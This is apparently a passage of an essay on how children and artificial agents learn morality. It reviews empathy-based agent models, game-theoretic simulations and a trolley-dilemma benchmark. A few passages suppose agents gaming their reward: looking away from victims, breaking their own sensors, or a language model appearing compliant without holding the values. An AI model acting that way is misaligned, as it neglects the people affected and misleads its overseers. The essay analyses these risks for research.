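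This can explain moral attitudes that have little to do with how much a victim suffers. Four-year-olds, for example, feel a stronger obligation to help members of their own group than outsiders. Chalik and Rhodes listened to parents discussing a picture book with their children. The parents said equally often that group members and outsiders deserved help, but they mentioned fairness more often when they talked about group members. If children learned only from seeing others in distress, they should learn as much from an outsider's distress as from a group member's.

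A defender of Blair can reply that the father's wince is itself a punishment, and that the amygdala could learn from it by the same rule. Culture would then change what children learn from but not how they learn. Adults' reactions, like other punishments, also can't by themselves teach a child that hitting and wearing odd clothes are wrong for different reasons. If adults solve this by pointing to the victim, children are learning partly from the victim's distress. Heyes herself says she has so far failed to find out how much of morality people inherit through culture.

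Another objection to learning from approval is that a child might stop sharing toys once her father is not there to approve. Heyes replies that animals persist longest with behaviour that people rewarded only some of the time, and no father rewards every act of sharing. This is true of animals, but the plain delta rule predicts that behaviour rewarded every time will last longer. A child rewarded every time comes to expect a reward of 1, and a child rewarded half the time expects about 0.5. After five unrewarded acts at a learning rate of 0.2, those expectations fall to 0.33 and 0.16. A model of how norms last would need something more, such as the uncertainty that Li and colleagues added to their model of fear.

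An experiment with invented acts could test whether children learn what is wrong mainly from a victim's distress or from adults' reactions. Children would see one act make a puppet cry while an adult smiles, and another make the puppet laugh while the adult looks upset. Children who learn mainly from distress should call the first act wrong even when nobody forbids it, while those who learn mainly from adults should condemn the second.

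### Working out the rule

Shaun Nichols, who criticised Blair's first theory, and his colleagues argue that people learn moral rules by rational inference from examples. On this view, a child learns more by reasoning than by conditioning. She considers possible rules and judges which one best fits the cases she has come across.

Suppose a boy hears adults scold children three times, each time for breaking someone else's toy. The rule might be "don't break toys", or it might be the broader "don't let toys get broken", which also covers children who merely stand by. Suppose also that standing by makes up two-thirds of the cases the broader rule covers. If the broader rule were the real one and the scoldings were a fair sample, each would have a one-in-three chance of being for breaking a toy, and the probability that all three were would be (1/3)³, or 1 in 27. Under the narrower rule, all three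 would certainly be for breaking a toy. If the boy began with no preference between the rules, he should now be about 96% sure of the narrower one.

A child who learns rationally could infer from three examples that causing harm is worse than allowing it, without seeing anyone cry. Learning from distress doesn't easily explain this distinction, because a broken toy upsets its owner just as much whether someone broke it or stood by and let it break. Cushman's explanation is that people can't store a value for everything they fail to do, but this doesn't explain why some rules do cover failures to act, such as a rule about feeding the dog. A rational learner can infer that rule after being scolded a few times for leaving the dog hungry.

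But the boy could work out the rules of a card game in the same way, and he wouldn't feel guilty about breaking them. The two accounts fit together fairly well if children learn from distress which rules matter and then infer how far those rules extend. The calculation also depends on the sample. Adults may not notice the children who stand by, in which case three scoldings are much weaker evidence about the rule.

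### Recognising what is wrong

Churchland proposes instead that moral knowledge resembles the ability to recognise a face. A child sees many examples of cruelty, and the connections in her brain gradually change until similar scenes produce similar patterns of activity. She can then recognise cruelty in a new form, such as a group chat that leaves out one girl, even if she can't define the word. A value attached to hitting isn't enough for this by itself, because leaving someone out of a chat looks nothing like a punch. Churchland's account also explains why moral development can be gradual and why people often judge faster than they can give reasons.

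A pattern recogniser still has to learn which examples belong together, and it could learn this from somebody's distress or from an adult who says "that was cruel". Churchland's view is mostly about the form the knowledge takes, so it is compatible both with learning from distress and with Heyes's view. Recognising cruelty also isn't enough to make someone avoid it, since a bully can know exactly how to hurt people.

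The two Iowa patients are a difficult case for any account that relies only on examples. Both had normal intelligence and perception, attentive parents and the same kind of upbringing as their well-behaved siblings. They had plenty of examples to infer rules or learn patterns from, yet as adults they reasoned about morality like children. Heyes can say that they couldn't learn from their parents' approval and disapproval, which is a kind of learning from reward. Nichols and Churchland would need to explain why inference or pattern recognition failed too. One possible explanation is that early frontal damage disrupted learning from experience much more generally, since both patients also did badly on the Tower of Hanoi, a non-moral puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

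## Artificial agents that learn from others' distress

Some researchers have built artificial agents that respond to another agent's distress roughly as Blair thinks children do. The agent detects the distress, turns it into an unpleasant signal of its own and adds that signal to the reward for its ordinary task:

r = r_task − w·d

Here d is the distress the agent perceives and w is the weight it gives that distress. If finishing a job earns 1, d is 0.6 and w is 2, the total is 1 − (2 × 0.6) = −0.2, so the job isn't worth finishing while the other agent suffers.

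In Plebe's model MONE, the owner's unhappy face deters theft only because Plebe gave the simulated amygdala's output a negative sign. Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead lets the agent learn what distress looks like from its own simulated pain. Heyes similarly suggests that babies come to dislike the sound of crying because they hear themselves cry when they feel bad.

### Pain as a failed prediction

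In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) treat pain as a sign that the body no longer works as expected. Their agent moves around a grid and predicts where each command will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, its controls fail, so a command to go right may move it left. The gap between the agent's predicted and actual positions counts as damage, and any damage triggers its pain state.

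The idea comes from the free energy principle, a theory of how the brain compares its predictions with what it senses. For a robot, the full formula is

F = ½(vision error)² + ½(body-position error)² + ½(movement error)²

The grid experiment uses a simplified version with only the movement error. The agent is a pentagon, and F is the sum of the squared errors in the coordinates of its five corners. Each grid square is 25 units wide, so an agent that goes one square left instead of right ends up 50 units from where it expected to be, and F is 5 × 50² = 12,500. The researchers cap F at 3,125 because the model uses only whether F is above zero, so the pain is either on or off.

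The pain signal goes to a network of 40 emotion neurons, 50 motor neurons and 40 perception neurons. These are spiking neurons, which accumulate input and fire a brief pulse when they reach a threshold. Pain makes 20 of the emotion neurons fire, and they activate motor neurons that turn the agent red, the model's equivalent of crying. The agent then perceives its own colour, and its perception neurons fire 200 milliseconds after the motor neurons started, while the motor neurons are still firing.

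A timed form of Hebbian learning connects perception neurons to motor neurons. If a perception neuron fires t milliseconds before a motor neuron, their connection grows by 0.25·e^(−t/10). If it fires t milliseconds after, the connection shrinks by 0.01·e^(−t/10). With a gap of 5 milliseconds, the connection gains 0.15 when the perception neuron fires first and loses 0.006 when it fires second, so overlapping activity strengthens the connection. After 100 rounds of training, seeing a red agent activates the observer's motor neurons, which activate its pain neurons.

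The observer doesn't turn red itself, because the sight of red inhibits some of the motor neurons needed to do so. This inhibition also allows the network to distinguish its own pain from another agent's. The network learns only half of the route from the other's colour to its own pain. Feng and colleagues fixed the other half, the connections between the emotion and motor neurons, in advance because they considered emotional expressions largely inherited.

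The rescue task is based on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions. Agent A, which has already been trained, is in a safe zone with a switch. Agent B is in a danger zone, where it eventually hits the dangerous object and turns red. When B turns red, A's pain neurons fire. When A happens to touch the switch, a passage opens, B escapes and turns green, and A's pain stops. A then uses ordinary reinforcement learning, with the end of its pain as the reward, to find the shortest path to the switch.

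Feng and colleagues don't report how often the rescue succeeded. Their experiment shows that relief from mirrored pain can teach an agent a helpful act, but it doesn't show that the agent would give anything up to help, because A had no other goal to pursue.

### Empathy that changes simulated dopamine

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, gave the rescuer a competing goal. In their model, the emotion neurons inhibit a group of simulated dopamine neurons. If S is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons and P is the predicted rate, then

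δ = S − P

D = 30δ

P ← P + 0.2δ

The agent's total reward is R = R_task + D, where D is the empathic reward. R adjusts the connections between neurons that represent the situation and neurons that select an action.

Suppose the dopamine neurons fire at a rate of 0.6 when all is well and 0.2 when the agent perceives distress, and that P has settled at 0.6. These rates are invented, but the constants are the model's own. When B gets hurt, δ is −0.4 and D is −12. If nobody helps, P falls towards 0.2 and the signal fades:

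| Steps since B got hurt | Empathic reward, D |
|---|---|
| 1 | −12.0 |
| 2 | −9.6 |
| 5 | −4.9 |
| 10 | −1.6 |

If A rescues B after ten steps, S returns to 0.6 and D rises to +10.7. A therefore receives a reward for ending B's distress, but the penalty for not helping B soon disappears. A can still respond to distress that has lasted a while, because its description of the situation includes a marker for whether B is suffering. But an agent that never discovers how to help would get used to the suffering.

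In the rescue task, each step costs A 1 point, reaching its own goal earns 10, and reaching a second location relieves B. The researchers varied the positions and when B got hurt. In one example, B turned red when A was close to its own goal, and A turned back to help first if it had full empathy. With no empathy, A walked four squares to its own goal although the rescue location was two squares away.

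Zhao and colleagues lowered A's empathy by adding inhibitory connections to its emotion neurons, and measured the result by how often those neurons fired. Empathy had a large effect after training:

| Empathy level | Rescues in every ten episodes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

Above 80%, A helped almost regardless of how far away the rescue location was. At intermediate levels, it helped much less often when the trip was long.

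The reward formula suggests that the most empathic agents help because D is large, though the researchers interpret their behaviour as following a duty: "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress." A began to help when D made up 47.3% of the sum of D and R_task. If R_task is the 10 points for A's own goal, D was then about 9, enough to outweigh a detour of nine steps. A larger D can outweigh any detour on a small grid, so A seems to follow an absolute rule. On a much larger grid, the same agent should sometimes leave B to suffer. On this explanation, the duty is a large weight in a sum, which Cushman thinks can't explain why some acts seem forbidden whatever their benefits.

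Zhao and colleagues also report that their agents, like people, had a stronger "altruistic preference" if they had more empathy. But they define this preference as D's share of the total reward, and D rises with the firing of the emotion neurons they use to measure empathy. The correlation follows from how they built the model, so it isn't independent evidence that the model works like a brain.

### Snowdrifts and robots

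In a second task, three agents share a grid with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points but deducts 4 from the agent that clears it, so that agent gains 2 while each of the others gains 6 without helping. The agents display their negative emotions, so each can respond to the others' distress.

The table gives the average number of drifts cleared when all three agents had the same empathy. In the restricted conditions, each agent could see only a small part of the 8 × 8 grid.

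| Empathy level | Whole grid visible | 5 × 5 view | 3 × 3 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 75% | 8.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Agents with moderate empathy cleared more snow when they could see less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents rely on others to clear it, which is harder with a restricted view. A test with mixed pairs supports this explanation. An agent with 75% empathy cleared less when its partner had 100% empathy, but nearly as much as a fully empathic agent when its partner rarely cleared any snow.

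The model also cleared more drifts than four alternatives. An ordinary deep reinforcement learner cleared 4.3, a version that simulates being in the other's position cleared 4.6, one that is penalized for unequal rewards cleared 6.2, and one that shares rewards cleared 6.7. With its empathy turned off, however, Zhao's model cleared only 0.3 drifts, far fewer than the ordinary learner, which had no empathy either. The two must therefore also differ in how they learn, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Comparing empathy levels within the same model is a fairer test, and it shows a clear effect.

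The group also tried the model on two small humanoid Nao robots. A person bent the blue robot's arm, and the robot learned to associate this with pain. When someone later bent the red robot's arm, the blue robot called out, "Stop it!" The researchers had fed the red robot's joint signals into the blue robot's perception neurons, so the demonstration skipped the difficult step of working out from observation that somebody else is hurt.

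### Caring about payoffs instead of pain

An agent can also take another's interests into account without simulated pain. *A Computational Model for Simulation of Moral Behavior* (Eliott and Ribeiro, 2014) proposes MultiA, an agent with a network that estimates a neighbour's well-being. The estimate feeds an artificial emotion of sympathy, which feeds a feeling of empathy, which affects the agent's own well-being. MultiA then learns which acts raise its own well-being.

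Eliott and Ribeiro planned to test three kinds of agent in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. "Moral" agents would usually cooperate, "immoral" ones would cooperate mainly with their own group, and "amoral" ones would imitate their neighbours. Agents with too few cooperative neighbours would drop out. The paper reports no results.

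Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, ran simulations of the same basic game. Active inference is an approach based on the free energy principle in which an agent chooses acts by their expected free energy. In these simulations, this mostly amounts to expected payoffs:

value = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

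λ is the agent's level of empathy, which the researchers set in advance. They say they don't model the sharing of emotion. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

If p is the chance that the partner will cooperate, cooperating is better than defecting by 5λ − p − 1. This has a surprising consequence:

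| Agent's empathy | Advantage of cooperating with a sure defector | Advantage of cooperating with a sure cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| λ = 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| λ = 0.6 | +2.0 | +1.0 |

An agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperates with a defector but exploits a cooperator, because it weighs its own loss against the partner's gain and ignores whether the partner deserves help. When it cooperates with a defector, the agent loses 1 point and the partner gains 4. When it cooperates with a cooperator, it loses 2 and the partner gains only 3.

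In the full simulations, pairs of equally empathic agents cooperated in just over half of the rounds at a λ of 0.4 and in 83% at 0.5. But when an agent with a λ of 0.6 met a selfish one, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and scored about 5 points less per round. Learning to predict the partner couldn't help, because nothing in the model lowers λ for a partner who takes advantage. Eliott and Ribeiro had anticipated this problem by letting their moral agents defect to isolate a neighbour who never cooperated.

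Predicting a partner's behaviour also didn't make selfish agents cooperate. Pairs that modelled each other but had a λ of zero never cooperated with each other, while pairs with the same ability and a λ of 0.6 did so in 95% of rounds. This illustrates that inferring another's suffering isn't enough to make an agent care about it, though the game makes the result almost inevitable because an agent that considers only the current round always earns more by defecting. Looking further ahead can partly replace concern. Against a partner that copied the agent's last move, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it planned one round ahead and 95% when it planned two.

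### Mirror-like units that drive escape

Zeng's group assumes that sharing another's pain leads to helping. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) offers some evidence that it can lead to self-protection instead. Mirror neurons are cells that fire both when an animal performs an act and when it sees another perform it. Wyrick trained small networks to play a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, cross rough ground, then looked for units that became more active when either character ran out of energy.

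The networks played as Frog and could hop, jump for flies, leap over rough ground or give Toad energy. Wyrick generated about six million game states and labelled each with the best move, and the networks learned to reproduce the labels. They didn't learn from rewards or from anything unpleasant. Helping was often the best move for selfish reasons, because neither character could advance far without the other.

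One network, with two hidden layers of 17 units, chose the labelled move in 92% of test cases. Four units in its first layer behaved somewhat like mirror neurons. One of them had an average activity of 0.003 when neither character was in distress, 0.054 when only Frog was, 0.039 when only Toad was, and 0.129 when both were.

All four of these units connected strongly to a second-layer unit that promoted leaping, which gets Frog away from danger. A separate unit promoted helping, with positive input from units that responded mainly to Toad. A third unit combined both kinds of input and also promoted helping. Wyrick calls this third route a functional version of affective empathy, but the clearest effect of the mirror-like signals was to make Frog save itself. A signal that doesn't distinguish an agent's own trouble from another's provides no basis for choosing helping over escaping.

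Wyrick inferred these routes from the strengths of connections in one network. To confirm them, someone would need to switch off the four units and see whether Frog leaps less or helps less. In the training run Wyrick plots, the mirror-like pattern also peaked early and then weakened as the network became more accurate, which makes it doubtful that ordinary training will produce lasting empathy.

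### Which parts of the brain are in the models

All these researchers refer to brain research, but none of their models contains separate counterparts of the amygdala and vmPFC.

| Model | Amygdala | vmPFC |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Part of a single emotion module | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Part of a single emotion module | None, though a formula adds the two rewards |
| MultiA | None | None |
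| Albarracin and colleagues | None | None, though a formula weighs the two payoffs |
| Wyrick | None | None |

Feng and colleagues name the amygdala as a source of fear, but they simulate pain, which they associate with the anterior cingulate cortex. Their model represents all emotion with one group of neurons. Zhao and colleagues go further by copying a specific pathway through which the anterior cingulate suppresses dopamine cells. Eliott and Ribeiro mention the orbitofrontal cortex only to explain why some people lack empathy. Albarracin and colleagues cite mirror neurons as inspiration, and Wyrick uses the term for units identified by their activity.

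The two formulas perform the function that common-currency theories attribute to the vmPFC. But a formula written by the programmer can't suffer damage, develop slowly or respond to context, so these agents can't be used to test what happens when the vmPFC fails. MONE copies the anatomy more closely, although its network doesn't choose between conflicting goals as Zhao's does.

### Why an agent might look away

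An agent that acts only to reduce the distress it perceives has a cheaper option than helping. Suppose it perceives a distress of 0.8. A rescue costs 0.5, looking away costs 0.1, and both bring the perceived distress to zero:

V(rescue) = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

V(look away) = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

The agent looks away. More distress wouldn't change its choice, just as it wouldn't for the man who saw a cyclist fall, because both options bring the same relief. The man could also value the cyclist's recovery, but this agent has no separate term for the victim's welfare.

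Zhao and colleagues argue that only an altruistic act can relieve the rescuer's empathic pain. This is true in their rescue task because the rescuer, A, receives the other agent B's colour wherever A goes. If A could turn its head or paint B green, the same reward would teach it to do that whenever it was easier than rescuing B. The snowdrift task with a restricted view comes closest to a test, since an agent might be able to avoid seeing the others. Fully empathic agents cleared fewer drifts with the smallest view, but they may just have failed to notice others' distress.

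One remedy is to make the reward depend on the agent's best estimate of the victim's real condition instead of on what it currently perceives. Looking away is then worth −0.1, because it carries a penalty and does nothing for the victim, while the rescue is still worth 0.3. The agent needs some memory for this, because it has to represent the victim as suffering even when the victim is out of sight.

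The designer also has to decide how the agent uses the estimate. If the agent judges each act by what it now expects the act to do to the victim, it has no reason to deceive itself. But if its reward depends on its later estimates, it could benefit from breaking its own sensors or accepting weak evidence that everyone is fine. The agents that Albarracin and colleagues built avoid this problem because the game shows them exactly what each partner receives.

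### Misread, faked and hidden distress

Outside a game, the agent has to infer who is suffering, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 30% of the agents it meets are hurt. Of those who are hurt, 90% show distress, and 10% of the others appear to show it because the agent misreads them. If someone shows distress, the chance that they are really hurt is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

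A rescue is then worth 0.79 × 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.14. The result changes if half of those who aren't hurt show distress, for example because they want attention.

| Case | Chance of real injury | Value of rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Distress shown, few false signals | 79% | +0.14 |
| Distress shown, many fakers | 44% | −0.15 |
| No distress shown, few false signals | 5% | −0.46 |

When many others fake distress, the agent stops helping anyone, including those who are really hurt. It also ignores victims who show no distress, such as someone who is unconscious, even though they may need help most.

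Still, this agent has a reason to look. Without looking, it would help nobody, because a 30% chance of injury makes a rescue worth 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.26. If it looks and there are few false signals, it sees distress 34% of the time, and a rescue is then worth 0.14, so looking is worth about 0.05 on average. For an agent whose only goal is to avoid perceiving distress, looking can only make things worse.

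Zhao and colleagues tested how an agent, A, responds to another agent, B, that sometimes fakes distress. B pretended to be in distress half of the time when it was safe, and it kept wandering into danger after each rescue. Over ten trials, an A with 95% empathy made 124 useful rescues and 63 useless ones, and it reached its own goal only four times. They then had A check whether B's surroundings resembled those in which A itself had suffered. With this check, A made no useless rescues and reached its own goal in all ten trials.

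The researchers acknowledge that this deception was easy to detect. A faker standing next to a real hazard might pass the check. The check could also reject honest victims, because A would have no reason to believe in a danger it had never experienced. For example, a robot that has only ever had its arm bent might ignore someone with a fever.

### Does helping in a grid world show moral judgement?

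The rescue tasks from Zeng's group leave out most of what Blair's theory is meant to explain, because A never has an opportunity to hurt B. B gets hurt by bumping into something, so nobody does anything wrong. An agent that responds the same way to an accident and an assault has the problem Nichols raised with his earthquake example.

Zhao's reward formula might still teach an agent to avoid harming others. If pushing B into a hazard turned B red, D would fall and the connections that led to the push would weaken. To test this, a modeller could place B on A's shortest path, beside a hazard, and see whether A walks around B or pushes through. The modeller could then add a third agent that hurts B, either on purpose or by accident. An agent capable of moral judgement should treat the third agent differently in the two cases, for example by refusing to help it if the harm was deliberate. Zhao's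 model does not represent intentions, so A would probably treat the two cases alike.

Researchers have also begun to build standard tests for moral behaviour. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small environments based on trolley dilemmas. In each, the agent earns an ordinary reward for reaching a goal, and a separate score measures how well it follows a ranked list of moral norms. Even a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs any improvement on the norms below it.

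In one environment, five people die if the agent does nothing. Flipping a switch leads to three deaths, and pushing a bystander onto the track leads to one. The norms are to avoid personally harming anyone and to minimise deaths. With the weights Rosen and colleagues use in their example, the higher norm counts 200 times as much as the lower one. The scores, out of 1, are:

| Act | Avoiding personal harm ranked first | Minimising deaths ranked first |
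|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

An agent that adds up distress and treats every death as equally bad would push, unless it had also learned an aversion to pushing. It would score almost nothing under the first ranking and do best under the second. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent follows a ranking someone else chose. This helps test whether a training method works, and Rosen and colleagues report that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning have important limitations. But a high score wouldn't show why an agent spared the bystander. It could have learned to avoid pushing because of the victim's distress, or because pushing wastes time.

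### Is a variable called pain an emotion?

Feng and colleagues criticise earlier work on artificial empathy for treating emotion as only a label for facial expressions or tones of voice. Their own agent has an internal state caused by damage. This state changes the agent's colour, and relief from it reinforces whatever the agent has just done. The state at least begins to meet Rolls's definition of emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce.

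However, the state tracks surprise better than it tracks damage. Suppose the agent tries to move one square right and a gust of wind carries it three squares right, to where it wants to go. It ends up 50 units from its predicted position, so F is 12,500, the same as when its controls are reversed, and the agent would be in "pain" even though the wind helped it. If the agent learned to expect reversed controls, F would return to zero and the "pain" would stop, although the damage would remain. Feng and colleagues call the model a prototype and say that real emotions involve many hormones and neural circuits.

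Even a better measure of damage wouldn't settle whether the agent feels anything. A modeller could rename the "pain" variable "error" without changing what the agent does, so its behaviour gives us no reason to take the word "pain" literally. Whether the agent feels anything may not matter for explaining how it learns to help, since the learning rule requires only a signal that the agent acts to reduce. It matters more for the claim that the agent has empathy in the ordinary sense, which includes sharing a feeling.

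### How language models acquire values

Today's language models acquire their values differently, and Wyrick describes the main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's feedback on a model's outputs guides its further training. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written set of principles, and feedback from an AI system then reinforces those principles. The teaching signal in both methods is closer to a parent's approval than to a playmate's tears, and neither method requires the model to have anything like pain or to observe a victim.

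Wyrick hopes that empathy-like mechanisms could complement these methods, because a model might learn to appear compliant without adopting the values behind the rules. Existing experiments are far from testing this. Zhao and colleagues' network has only about 16,000 parameters and recognises distress as a change of colour on a grid. A language model would have to infer distress from what people write, including people who exaggerate or hide it.
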